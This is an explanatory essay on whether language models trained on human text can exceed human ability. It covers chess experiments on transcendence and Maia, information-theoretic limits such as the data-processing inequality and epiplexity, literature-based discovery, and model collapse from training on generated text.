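A corpus might limit a model's ideas even if it doesn't limit the model's skill. Adam Mastroianni, who writes the newsletter Experimental History, imagines a very capable AI in ancient Greece that has learned everything people knew at the time. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a passage in which someone asks this AI how to land on the Moon. It answers that nobody can, because "the moon is a god floating in the sky."

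Popular Science itself takes a similar view, that a language model can at most repeat or combine researchers' predictions about a future breakthrough. Its main example is TimeCapsuleLLM, a model that a student, Hayk Grigorian, trained as a hobby project on 90 gigabytes of text published in London between 1800 and 1875. Given the start of a sentence about 1834, the model wrote about protests and petitions in the streets, and then about Lord Palmerston. This is good evidence that a model picks up the subjects of its period, but much of TimeCapsuleLLM's other output is incoherent, so it is poor evidence about whether a stronger model could produce ideas beyond them.

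The Greeks did not all agree about the Moon, however. Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that it was made of earth, and in the second century AD the satirist Lucian wrote a story in which a typhoon carries him and his companions there (Jones, 2026, *Space travel, ancient Greek style*). A perfect predictor of Greek text would have to be able to write in all these ways, and the prompt would affect which one it used. A common belief is therefore not much of a barrier, but missing knowledge is a bigger one. Nobody knew how to build a rocket, so Mastroianni's AI would have had no useful advice to give even if it had agreed with Anaxagoras.

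Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had top marks throughout school but was shocked to find during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had learned. In his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, he argues that current models are like the student he was, and that they fill in gaps between things people already know. He contrasts them with Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre against everything in his "training dataset", and with Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who proposed editing genes with CRISPR, which biologists knew as a bacterial immune system. Fortune (2025) also reports Wolf's view that great discoveries and works of art are usually the most interesting option rather than the most likely one.

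Wolf doesn't think human text limits skill. He expects models soon to produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. He also admires move 37, which astonished experts when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016, but calls it a top student's answer to a problem already defined by the rules of Go. He thinks something on Einstein's level would be more like inventing Go. He estimates that perhaps one or two such shifts happen in science each year, so nearly all scientists fail his standard too.

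His example of Copernicus is weaker than it looks. In the preface to his book, Copernicus cited ancient authors who had said that the Earth moves, so the idea was already in the texts he had read, as a rare opinion. A perfect predictor would produce rare opinions as often as they appear in the text, so it would occasionally write that everyone is wrong. But most people who have said so were wrong themselves, and a model that reproduced unpopular opinions at that rate would have no particular tendency to pick the good ones. Copernicus did years of calculation to test his. Whether prediction teaches a model to test opinions is a harder question than whether it can produce unpopular ones.

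Post-training probably also contributes to the obedience that bothers Wolf, who says the field is trying to build compliant assistants. A base model will continue a flat-Earther's pamphlet as readily as a textbook. Wolf suggests testing models on a recent discovery that they can't have read about, to see whether they begin to generate the right questions.

### LeCun's objection to text

LeCun agreed with Wolf that language models lack the ability to find the right questions. On the Big Technology Podcast, he distinguished between remembering a great deal, solving new problems and finding the right problem to work on, and said language models have only the first of these abilities. But his main objection, that models trained on text won't even reach human level, goes further than the ceiling argument.

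He has repeated this often. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him telling the podcast's host that "just scaling up LLMs" will not produce human-level AI. In January 2026 Storyboard18 reported an interview in which he called large language models a dead end for superintelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience there in April that the industry's bet on large language models reaching human level was "complete BS". He has a financial interest in the matter because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative.

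One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of data in vision and in text. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries roughly a megabyte per second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes, which he compares with 400,000 years of reading. From these figures, reproduced in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he concludes that training on text alone will never be enough. Text may well leave out something essential, but counting bytes can't show what it is, and his conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Children born blind receive almost none of those bytes and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, and what the eye sends from one moment to the next is highly repetitive.

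LeCun's argument about planning is better. To choose an action sensibly, a system needs what he calls a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. The system can then search for a series of actions that leads to its goal. LeCun and Manyika discuss systems in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. LeCun says these are no longer pure language models, so a new theorem from such a system would not refute him. Much of the apparent dispute between LeCun and people who are impressed by recent products is about which systems count as pure language models.

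The failures LeCun cites are mostly physical. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he told a Paris conference in the summer of 2026 that there were still no fully self-driving cars or domestic robots, and that no machine could do what a ten-year-old can. These are fair examples if "human level" means being able to do everything people do, but they are weak evidence about proofs, programs or essays. A system could surpass every human at those without being able to clear a table. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in all domains, and he thinks that within five years we might, at best, be convinced we are on a good path.

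### Where the two arguments part

Someone who accepts the prediction argument can also accept that a perfect fit reproduces human text, mistakes and all. Someone who accepts the ceiling argument can admit that such a fit would be extraordinarily hard to achieve. What they disagree about is mostly a matter of fact:

- Does a model trained on many people make the mistakes of a typical one, or do different people's mistakes cancel out, so that it can beat the best of them?
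- Does human text contain enough information about the world to work out things that none of its authors knew?
- Does training to predict lead a network to the laws behind the data, such as Kepler's ellipses, or to a patchwork of rules that predicts almost as well?
- If a model has learned more skill than its examples show, can a prompt or a little fine-tuning bring it out?
- How far can a model get without learning from the results of its own actions, which David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, consider essential?
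- Can a model come up with an idea that was missing from its corpus, and tell that it is a good one?

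## How a model trained on many people can outperform each of them

A perfect predictor of human text makes mistakes as often as people do, but people don't all make the same ones. If one chess player overlooks a bishop and another miscounts an exchange of pieces, a model that has learned from both might avoid both errors. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this can happen and tests it on chess. It defines transcendence as a model scoring higher than the best member of the group it learned to imitate.

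### Why copying alone never beats the best source

Suppose k people answer questions from the same pool. (The paper calls them experts, however weak they are.) Write f_i(y|x) for the probability that person i gives answer y to question x, and r(x, y) for the reward, which could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Person i's score is

R(f_i) = E[Σ f_i(y|x) r(x, y)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers and E is the average over the test questions. For each question in the training data, chance decides which of the k people supplies the answer, and the model doesn't see their names. The best possible fit, f̂, is therefore the average of the people's probabilities:

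f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x).

Transcendence means that R(f̂) is greater than the largest R(f_i). But the score is linear in the probabilities, so the score of the average is the average of the scores:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i).

If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model trained on their moves that draws from its learned probabilities will find it 60% of the time. This result, Proposition 1 in the paper, holds even with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, so more training won't change it. It assumes that every person is equally likely to answer every question, which isn't true of most human writing because people tend to choose their subjects.

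### Low temperature as a vote

A developer can leave the model as it is and change how it picks from its probabilities. If the model gives an answer the probability q, sampling at temperature τ gives it a probability proportional to q^(1/τ). At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. If the model gives one answer 70% and another 30%, it will choose the first 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 97% of the time at 0.25, and practically always near 0. (Zhang and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, in a way that doesn't return the original probabilities at 1, but their proofs only need the limit near 0, which is the same.)

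Since the learned probabilities are an average over people, the most likely answer is the one with the most support among them. Always choosing that answer is equivalent to taking a plurality vote. According to Proposition 2, a model outperforms every person it learned from at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the winner of this vote scores higher than the best person.

A model can outperform its source even when it is trained on just one careless person. In Proposition 3, that person knows every right answer but sometimes picks at random from all the options. The mistakes are spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer always has the most support, and the model makes fewer mistakes than the person.

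A model can also outperform specialists who guess outside their own subject (Proposition 4). Suppose there are ten specialists, each with a different subject, and every question has 20 possible answers. Questions are split equally among the ten subjects. Each specialist is always right in their own subject and has a one in 20 chance of being right in the others, for an average score of 14.5%. On any given question, the right answer gets an average of 14.5% of the specialists' answers, and each of the 19 wrong answers gets 4.5%. A model that learns these probabilities and always picks the most likely answer scores 100%.

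Voting helps less when people make the same mistake for the same reason, as they often do, than when they guess at random. Suppose that in 90% of chess positions, 70% of players find the best move. In the other 10% of positions, only 30% find it, while 50% play the same tempting but bad move and the rest choose various others. If all the players are equally good, each finds the best move 66% of the time, and so does a model sampled at a temperature of 1. A model that always plays the most likely move finds it 90% of the time. Over a game of 40 moves, that reduces the number of inferior moves from about 14 to 4.

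Those last four are shared errors, which statisticians call correlated, and voting can't remove them. It makes them worse, because the model used to find the best move in 30% of the hard positions and now never does. More data wouldn't help either, since a million players of this kind would still vote five to three for the bad move.

Voting also does little to help the model beat an exceptional player. A player who finds the best move 95% of the time would still beat the model in this example, and adding that player's games to a corpus of many thousands would hardly change the vote. The model can beat the best player in a group much more easily when the players are roughly equal in strength than when they range from beginners to grandmasters.

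### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues used games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another with a cap of 1300 and a third with a cap of 1500. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the average Lichess rating as 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

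The models were small, with 50 million parameters each. They were trained to predict the next character in chess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and were never given a board, the rules or any player's rating. A model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts. To estimate a model's rating, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, whose Lichess ratings they had estimated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140.

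At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although elsewhere the paper gives the 1000 model a rating nearer 1450. Both exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as Proposition 1 predicts. The third model didn't exceed its cap at any temperature. So the clearest success is the 1000 model, which learned from some of the weakest players on the site and reached a roughly average rating.

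The improvement came mostly from a few positions. The researchers took 100 games that the weakest model had played at low temperature and compared each move with 100 moves it might have made at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until it makes one blunder, and that the vote mainly removes blunders. The model still played Stockfish's first choice in only 30% of positions, up from 23%.

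Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is something like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player isn't just random slips. To check this, they measured the entropy of the moves people chose in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Entropy was lower when the cap was higher, so stronger players do agree more.

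This is only moderate support. Positions that occur so often come largely from the opening, where stronger players agree partly because they have memorised the same lines. Lower entropy could also mean that the players make fewer mistakes, which would leave the vote less to correct even if they didn't share the mistakes they do make. The two successful models also reached roughly the same rating despite different caps, so a small network that plays without the board position as input may be unable to get much beyond 1500 on human games of any quality. Training larger models with the same caps would help distinguish these explanations.

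### What the Maia models show about shared mistakes

The Maia chess models are a useful second case because their developers wanted them to play like humans, not to win. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine models, each on 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Maia doesn't search ahead. It plays the move it predicts a human would be most likely to make, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 0.

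The models turned out stronger than the players they imitate. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, a Lichess post by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compares a game against the weakest Maia to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. That model's Lichess profile has shown ratings of 1520 for bullet (the fastest games), 1432 for blitz (which lies in between) and 1576 for classical (the slowest), all at least 230 points above the top of the band it learned from. The people who choose to play against a bot may not be typical, but these ratings come from a great many actual games on the site, whereas the ratings in the transcendence experiment come from 300 games against an engine. Because two such different tests agree, the basic effect is hard to doubt.

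Maia's results also suggest that a sizeable minority of even the worst blunders survive the vote. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, found that when a player makes a gross mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Since Maia always plays the move it predicts, it would have made the same mistake in those positions. Its developers had thought that weak players might simply be stronger players who blunder at random more often, which would have made the blunders impossible to predict.

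Anderson and colleagues give an example of a tempting but wrong pawn move. The models predict that players stop making this move at a rating of about 1500. If players below that level voted on what to play, they would choose it every time, however many of them voted. Removing the error requires learning from better players or from something other than a vote.

Human players still disagree often enough that a vote could help. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of Maia, which predicts 57.1% of human moves, so people choose a different move in over 40% of positions. Many of those other moves are as good as the predicted one, though, so this figure doesn't measure how much a vote could gain. (Despite its name, the Chessformer design is unrelated to the models in the transcendence paper.)

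The effect seems to disappear among strong players. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, a model called Allie played against people of many skill levels.

The versions that didn't search ahead, including one that always took the likeliest move, did progressively worse as their opponents got stronger. The paper (2024) reports that none of them matched expert players, and that a version that also searched ahead did better against opponents rated around 2500. A likely reason is that strong players find their moves by calculating many steps ahead. A model that can't predict the results of those calculations is far from the perfect fit that the propositions assume, so the vote has to make up for the model's own errors before it can improve on anyone.

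A network can play chess well without searching. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) cites a 270-million-parameter network that reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 without search after training on move evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. Badanin's own model, with 210 million parameters, learned from more than a billion games by people rated 1800 and above. Playing its top choice each time, it reached 1837 on a scale that Stockfish's developers use, which isn't directly comparable with Lichess ratings. A network seems to learn much less from imitating human moves than from an engine's evaluations, and no model in these papers surpasses the best human players by imitation alone.

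### Votes on written answers

Voting is harder in prose than in chess, because there are many ways to write the same answer. Temperature acts on one token at a time, regardless of meaning. Suppose 60% of writers give the right answer in six equally common wordings, and 40% give the same wrong answer in identical words. The wrong answer is then the most likely text, even though most writers gave the right one. A developer can avoid this by sampling many complete answers and counting how often each conclusion appears.

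Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages. The models answered better at lower temperatures, but nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would have done on the same questions, so the result doesn't show transcendence. Nobody seems to have run a natural-language equivalent of the chess experiment, which would need a large body of prose by writers of known skill.

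Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, avoided the problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. They built a web of some 54,500 facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and things. Each simulated source had its own version, with a set share of the facts correct and the rest replaced by plausible errors, such as the wrong country. The sources produced short paragraphs in simple English, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on these paragraphs.

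With 100 sources that each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always took the likeliest answer. At a temperature of 1, it stayed close to 20%. The likeliest answer was usually right because, on a typical question, about 20 sources agree on the right answer, while the other 80 are scattered over many different wrong answers. With only three sources, there is a 51% chance that none of them has a given fact right, in which case choosing the most common answer can't recover it.

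Abreu and colleagues call this mode skill denoising.

This requires the sources to make their errors independently, which the simulation guaranteed. But Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it. The problem is worse on the web, because a hundred pages that copied a false date from one another count as a hundred votes.

Denoising can make a model better than the typical writer it learned from, and better than the best one if the writers have similar skill and make different mistakes. It can't make the model better than those same writers would be if they voted. Zhang and colleagues write that their results give no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond a human expert.

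### Learning from whoever knows the subject

Shared misconceptions do less harm if the people who hold them mostly write about other subjects. In skill selection, the second mode in the taxonomy, sources write more about the subjects they know. Proposition 1 doesn't apply here because it assumes that all sources contribute equally to every question.

Write g(i|x) for the share of the text on question x that comes from person i. The best fit is now Σ g(i|x) f_i(y|x), an average whose weights change from question to question. For two people, a and b, the model can beat both only if

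E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is the reward that a expects on question x. On the whole, in other words, each person must write more about the questions on which they do better. The condition comes from writing down what it takes to beat a and what it takes to beat b, and adding the two inequalities.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. Each writes 90% of the text about their own field, and the other writes the rest. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. A model trained on this text and sampled at a temperature of 1 answers correctly with probability 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, so it outscores both of them without any vote.

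To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each source knowledge of some of them. Each source knew only 1% of all the facts in one version and 10% in another. With enough sources, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, and it did better the more strictly the sources kept to what they knew. Even in the least strict version, a source wrote a fact from a cluster it knew nothing about only a fifth as often as one from a cluster it knew perfectly.

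Human authors may be less disciplined, and because the condition concerns shares of the text, the number of authors matters too. A cardiologist writes more about heart disease than any one patient does, but a thousand patients on a forum can easily write more than the cardiologist. A model trained on both would need some way to tell them apart, such as their style or the site where the text appeared.

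Selection explains the breadth of chatbots well, because it can make a model better than any one person across all fields combined. Within a field, selection can make a model no better on each question than the person who answers that question best. The model could still beat every individual cardiologist overall if each is strongest on different questions, but selection can't give it an answer that none of them had.

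### Facts that no single source knew

In the remaining mode, skill generalisation, a model answers questions that don't occur in the training text and that no source could answer alone. One source might have written that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. A model that combines these facts can identify who governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

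For this test Abreu and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and sources that each knew a single cluster of facts. They also trained it on 80,000 two-step facts whose steps both came from the same cluster, so it could learn what two-step questions look like. They then asked the model about two-step facts whose steps came from different clusters.

The model got 34% of these right. Guessing the most common answer of the right type, such as the most common country, would have scored 20%. Training on varied phrasings of the single facts raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step before answering raised it to over 60%. Once the model has named Galadron Abyss, it only has to supply a fact that some source knew, which makes the problem one of selection.

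The 34% is low, given that the model had learned nearly all of the single facts. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model should learn to combine facts if training favours simpler solutions. A model could store every two-step example separately, or it could store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. The second option is simpler once the two-step examples would take more space than the single facts and the rule together. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, so the model should have learned the rule unless the rule took a lot of space to store. Either it did, or the preference for simple solutions is weaker in real networks than Abreu and colleagues assume. Preliminary runs suggested that larger models would not do much better.

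Even so, generalisation is the only one of the three modes that produces answers nobody in the corpus had. It could let a model outperform the best author in a field and go beyond everything humanity has written on a question. It is less clear whether a model could outperform humanity working together, since the two sources could have found out who governs Galadron Abyss by talking to each other. But most people whose knowledge fits together never meet, which is why some researchers have looked for discoveries by combining published papers.

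All of this concerns skills and facts that the sources already had, at least in pieces. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", where a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had. Deriving Kepler's ellipses from Brahe's journal would probably count as skill discovery, since the journal doesn't contain any part of the law.

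## Whether the information in the text sets a limit

A theorem called the data-processing inequality sets a limit on what a model can learn from its training text, but that limit is not at human level. The theorem is behind some people's argument that a model can't go beyond everything its sources knew, because it only computes with their text and computing creates no new information.

### The data-processing inequality

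Let W be something about the world that we are unsure of, D a corpus, and Z a model trained on that corpus. The mutual information

I(W; D) = H(W) − H(W | D)

is the number of bits by which the corpus reduces the uncertainty about W, on average. If training uses only the corpus and some random numbers, then

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D),

so the model can't tell us more about W than the corpus does. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to language models and give a short proof. The information that the corpus and the model together carry about W splits in two ways:

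I(W; D, Z) = I(W; D) + I(W; Z | D) = I(W; Z) + I(W; D | Z).

The term I(W; Z | D) is the information about W that the model would add for someone who already had the whole corpus. It is zero because everything in the model came from the corpus or from random numbers unrelated to W. The last term, I(W; D | Z), can't be negative, so I(W; Z) is at most I(W; D).

Suppose nobody has measured some physical constant, and its value could lie in any of 1,024 equally likely intervals, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. If known laws and related measurements in the training text rule out all but 256 of the intervals, the text supplies 2 of those bits. A laboratory measurement could supply the other 8. Without it, the model's best guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, however large the model is and however long it runs.

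The same inequality applies to people. An astronomer who only reads can't learn more about the sky than the library contains. The bound doesn't depend on what any author understood. Brahe never worked out the shape of Mars's orbit, but his journal contained information about it, so a model trained on the journal could derive the shape without violating the theorem.

### Why the inequality doesn't cap skill

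Under the inequality, anything that follows from a text counts as already in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best result each player can force from every position. Given the rules, the entropy of that result is zero, so in this sense the page already contains all the information about it. But there are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, and nobody has worked out the result from the starting position. Similarly, people took about 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, although the proof required no new measurements.

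A system that is better than people at working out what follows from the available information can surpass them without having any information they lack. The chess program AlphaZero is the usual example, since it started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. Factoring the products in Yudkowsky's lists is the same kind of work.

The inequality has no term for the amount of computation required. To say how much a real model could get out of a corpus, we need a measure of information that accounts for it.

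### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose such a measure. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T. A longer program can capture more of the regularities in the data, which then take fewer bits to encode. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises the total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data (the name is short for "epistemic complexity"). The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to a learner with that much time.

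For example, suppose a program of 200 bits encodes some dataset in 120,000 bits, while a program of 5,000 bits encodes it in 100,000. The longer program has the smaller total, 105,000 bits against 120,200. If no program within the time limit has a smaller total, the data have an epiplexity of 5,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 100,000 bits. A page of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, and a page that repeats one word has little of either.

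With these definitions, computing can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed, say 256 bits, into a million bits that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. (Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.) The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, but it looks like nearly a million to a learner with realistic limits on its time. But all of this new information is noise, so there is nothing to learn from it.

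Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to find out when computing creates something learnable. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each either on or off, and a fixed rule determined every cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran the automata for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the conditional Shannon entropy is zero under every rule.

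Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the models' loss quickly fell to its minimum. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, and the output was effectively noise to them. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as the models used more computing, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three datasets came from nearly identical programs that did the same amount of work, so the value of computed data depends on what is computed. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a physics paper, similarly observes that running a simulation turns implicit structure into a form that a limited learner can use.

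Even the order of the text affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from Lichess, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. It is much harder to recover the moves from the final position than to work out the position from the moves. The models that saw the position first made worse predictions but learned more structure. After fine-tuning, they were clearly better than the other models at judging which side had the advantage, and about equally good at chess puzzles.

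### Learning a method that the source never used

Finzi and colleagues also challenge the view that a model can at best match the process that produced its data. They note that anyone who holds this view could reasonably conclude that pretraining on human data can't make AI more intelligent than humans.

In one test, a program generated a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, then used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The model's input was part of the table, followed by the sequence. To predict well, the model had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols so far. The program never did this, because it had the whole table. The model's final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that uses the visible part of the table and estimates the rest.

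This is good evidence that prediction can teach a method that the source of the data never used. But the method was simple. In a harder test, researchers hid some of the starting cells of a rule 30 automaton, and the computation the model needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it had to try every possibility. A model can learn to work backwards from a result when a shortcut exists, but we can't expect training to find one otherwise.

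Epiplexity also measures how much structure data contains, not how useful that structure is. A model could learn a lot of structure from the spelling habits of medieval scribes and be no better at physics. Epiplexity is also hard to estimate. The simpler of two methods takes the area between the loss curve and its final level. This method isn't rigorous, and it usually gives a figure several times higher than the more careful method. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives a signal that can be computed efficiently enough to train a model on directly.

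Still, the estimates weaken LeCun's comparison between the bytes a child sees and the bytes in text. With equal computing, Finzi and colleagues found more learnable structure in web text than in chess games or small images. Over 99% of the information in the images, such as exact pixel values, was effectively random.

The estimates also suggest that a fixed corpus eventually runs out of structure for models that follow the usual scaling laws. With unlimited computing, the epiplexity these models can extract grows in proportion to n^(1−β), where n is the number of tokens and β is the exponent on the data term in the Chinchilla law. If β is about 0.37, roughly the value Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, ten times as much text contains only a little over four times as much structure.

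### Discoveries already in the literature

Human text sometimes implies things that none of its authors has noticed. In 1986, by reading the titles of medical papers, Don Swanson identified fish oil as a possible treatment for Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he noticed that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped, and that a component of fish oil reduced both. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a software tool for finding such links, adds that patients' red blood cells were unusually stiff and that fish oil made red cells more flexible.

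The papers on fish oil didn't mention Raynaud's in their titles, and nobody had connected the two. Swanson called this kind of link "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists several others he found, including one between magnesium and migraine.

His method resembles the two-step questions that Abreu and colleagues put to their model, but the search is much harder. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible links by how many connections the two topics shared. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A method in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and ranked fish oil between 45th and 141st, depending on how it filtered the candidates. A doctor with enough money to test only the top ten candidates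 would have missed fish oil even with the best of these rankings. The literature contained the link, but it also contained many others that the programs ranked at least as high.

Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did something similar for materials in 2019. They trained word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and give similar lists to words used in similar contexts, on about 3.3 million abstracts. They then looked for materials whose names had lists similar to that of "thermoelectric", a word for materials that turn heat into electricity. They repeated the search for several past years, each time using only abstracts published before that year. Over the next five years, a top-50 candidate was about eight times as likely as a random material from the abstracts to be studied as a thermoelectric. It was about three times as likely when compared only with materials that had a suitable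 electronic structure. These figures show that the embeddings helped predict which materials scientists would study, which isn't quite the same as predicting which would work.

### Models against neuroscientists

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this ability in language models. Neuroscientists on the team took 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and changed the result in each one while keeping the text coherent. Human experts and the models then had to pick the original from each pair. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as a model's choice, so the test measured prediction directly, without requiring the model to answer a question.

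The models averaged 81.4% correct and the 171 experts 63.4%, where guessing would have scored 50%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on a question raised the human score to 66.2%. Every model beat the human average, including Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, which are now very old and small. Base models did better than versions trained for conversation, so the advantage didn't come from post-training.

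The data-processing inequality also sets a minimum on how much information the text contained. Each pair has two equally likely answers, or 1 bit of uncertainty. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the models, which were right 81.4% of the time, supplied about 0.31 bits per question, and the typical expert, who was right 63.4% of the time, supplied about 0.05. The models computed their choices from their training text and the abstracts, so the two sources together must have contained at least 0.31 bits per question, most of which the typical expert didn't use.

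Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they must have been using the background and methods as well. But scientists write their abstracts after they know the result, and the background section may hint at it. A model that picks up such hints would score well on this test without being able to predict an experiment that nobody has run. Choosing between two results is also easier than coming up with the right one.

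Different questions were hard for models and for people. The correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between one model and another but only 0.15 between models and experts. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well. The patterns that models use evidently don't depend on reading in the order that people do.

### Training on a model's own writing

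If a corpus has consequences that nobody has worked out, a model might write some of them down and then train on them. This risks model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on more and more text from earlier models. Suppose one writer in a thousand mentions some unusual fact. A sample of 1,000 passages from a perfect model of these writers has a 37% chance of leaving the fact out, and if it does, a new model trained only on that sample can't learn it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes collapse to such sampling errors, to networks that can't represent the data exactly, and to imperfect training. These errors accumulate from one generation of models to the next.

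The danger is greatest when generated text replaces human text. Mixing in real data can help, but researchers disagree about how much. According to the same review, even a small proportion of generated text can cause collapse. In one study described in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), the error levelled off when generated text was mixed with real data. In another, researchers argued that keeping all the earlier data only delays the collapse.

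Li and colleagues explain collapse with the data-processing inequality: if each model learns only from the previous one, its information about the world can't increase. They conclude that generated text helps only if something from outside, such as a proof checker or the result of running a program, selects what the model learns from. They are right that the loop can't add facts, but this measure of information doesn't explain why a proof checker helps. If the corpus already states the axioms and the rules of proof, those determine which proofs are valid, so the checker adds no information. It helps by computing which proofs are valid, and their formula leaves out computation.

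There is also direct evidence that a model can improve by training on its own unchecked text. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (May 2026), Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues had small base models write without a prompt, then fine-tuned them on about 5 million tokens of the result without filtering it for quality or correctness. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. Its gains on two multiple-choice tests, one of school science and one of common sense, lasted through all 40 passes over the text. On school mathematics problems, the text written at the highest temperature produced a sharp early gain that faded almost completely with further training. The gains in code were modest. Training on the same amount of ordinary text didn't help with mathematics and made the model worse at code.

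A one-billion-parameter Llama model gained nothing in mathematics and got worse at code. Text from a stronger model didn't necessarily help either, and Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own writing. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that the training strengthens abilities the model already has but doesn't fully use.

This doesn't violate the inequality, because mutual information measures what someone with unlimited computing power could recover from a model's parameters, not how well the model performs. Mutual information and performance can even move in opposite directions. When Alemohammad and colleagues gave the same treatment to Pythia-6.9B, the number of passages they could get it to reproduce word for word fell from about 540 to about 34, while its score on the science test rose by about 2.5 percentage points.

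A more ambitious approach is to look for connections between documents. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write one document from another on a related subject, then used it to make their corpus much larger. They pretrained a model with 3 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens of old and new text and report strong results against models that used the same amount of computation. The new documents went beyond paraphrase by taking an idea from the original and developing it differently. This is closer to what Swanson did, though better test scores don't show that any of the documents contained a discovery.

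### Which limits are real

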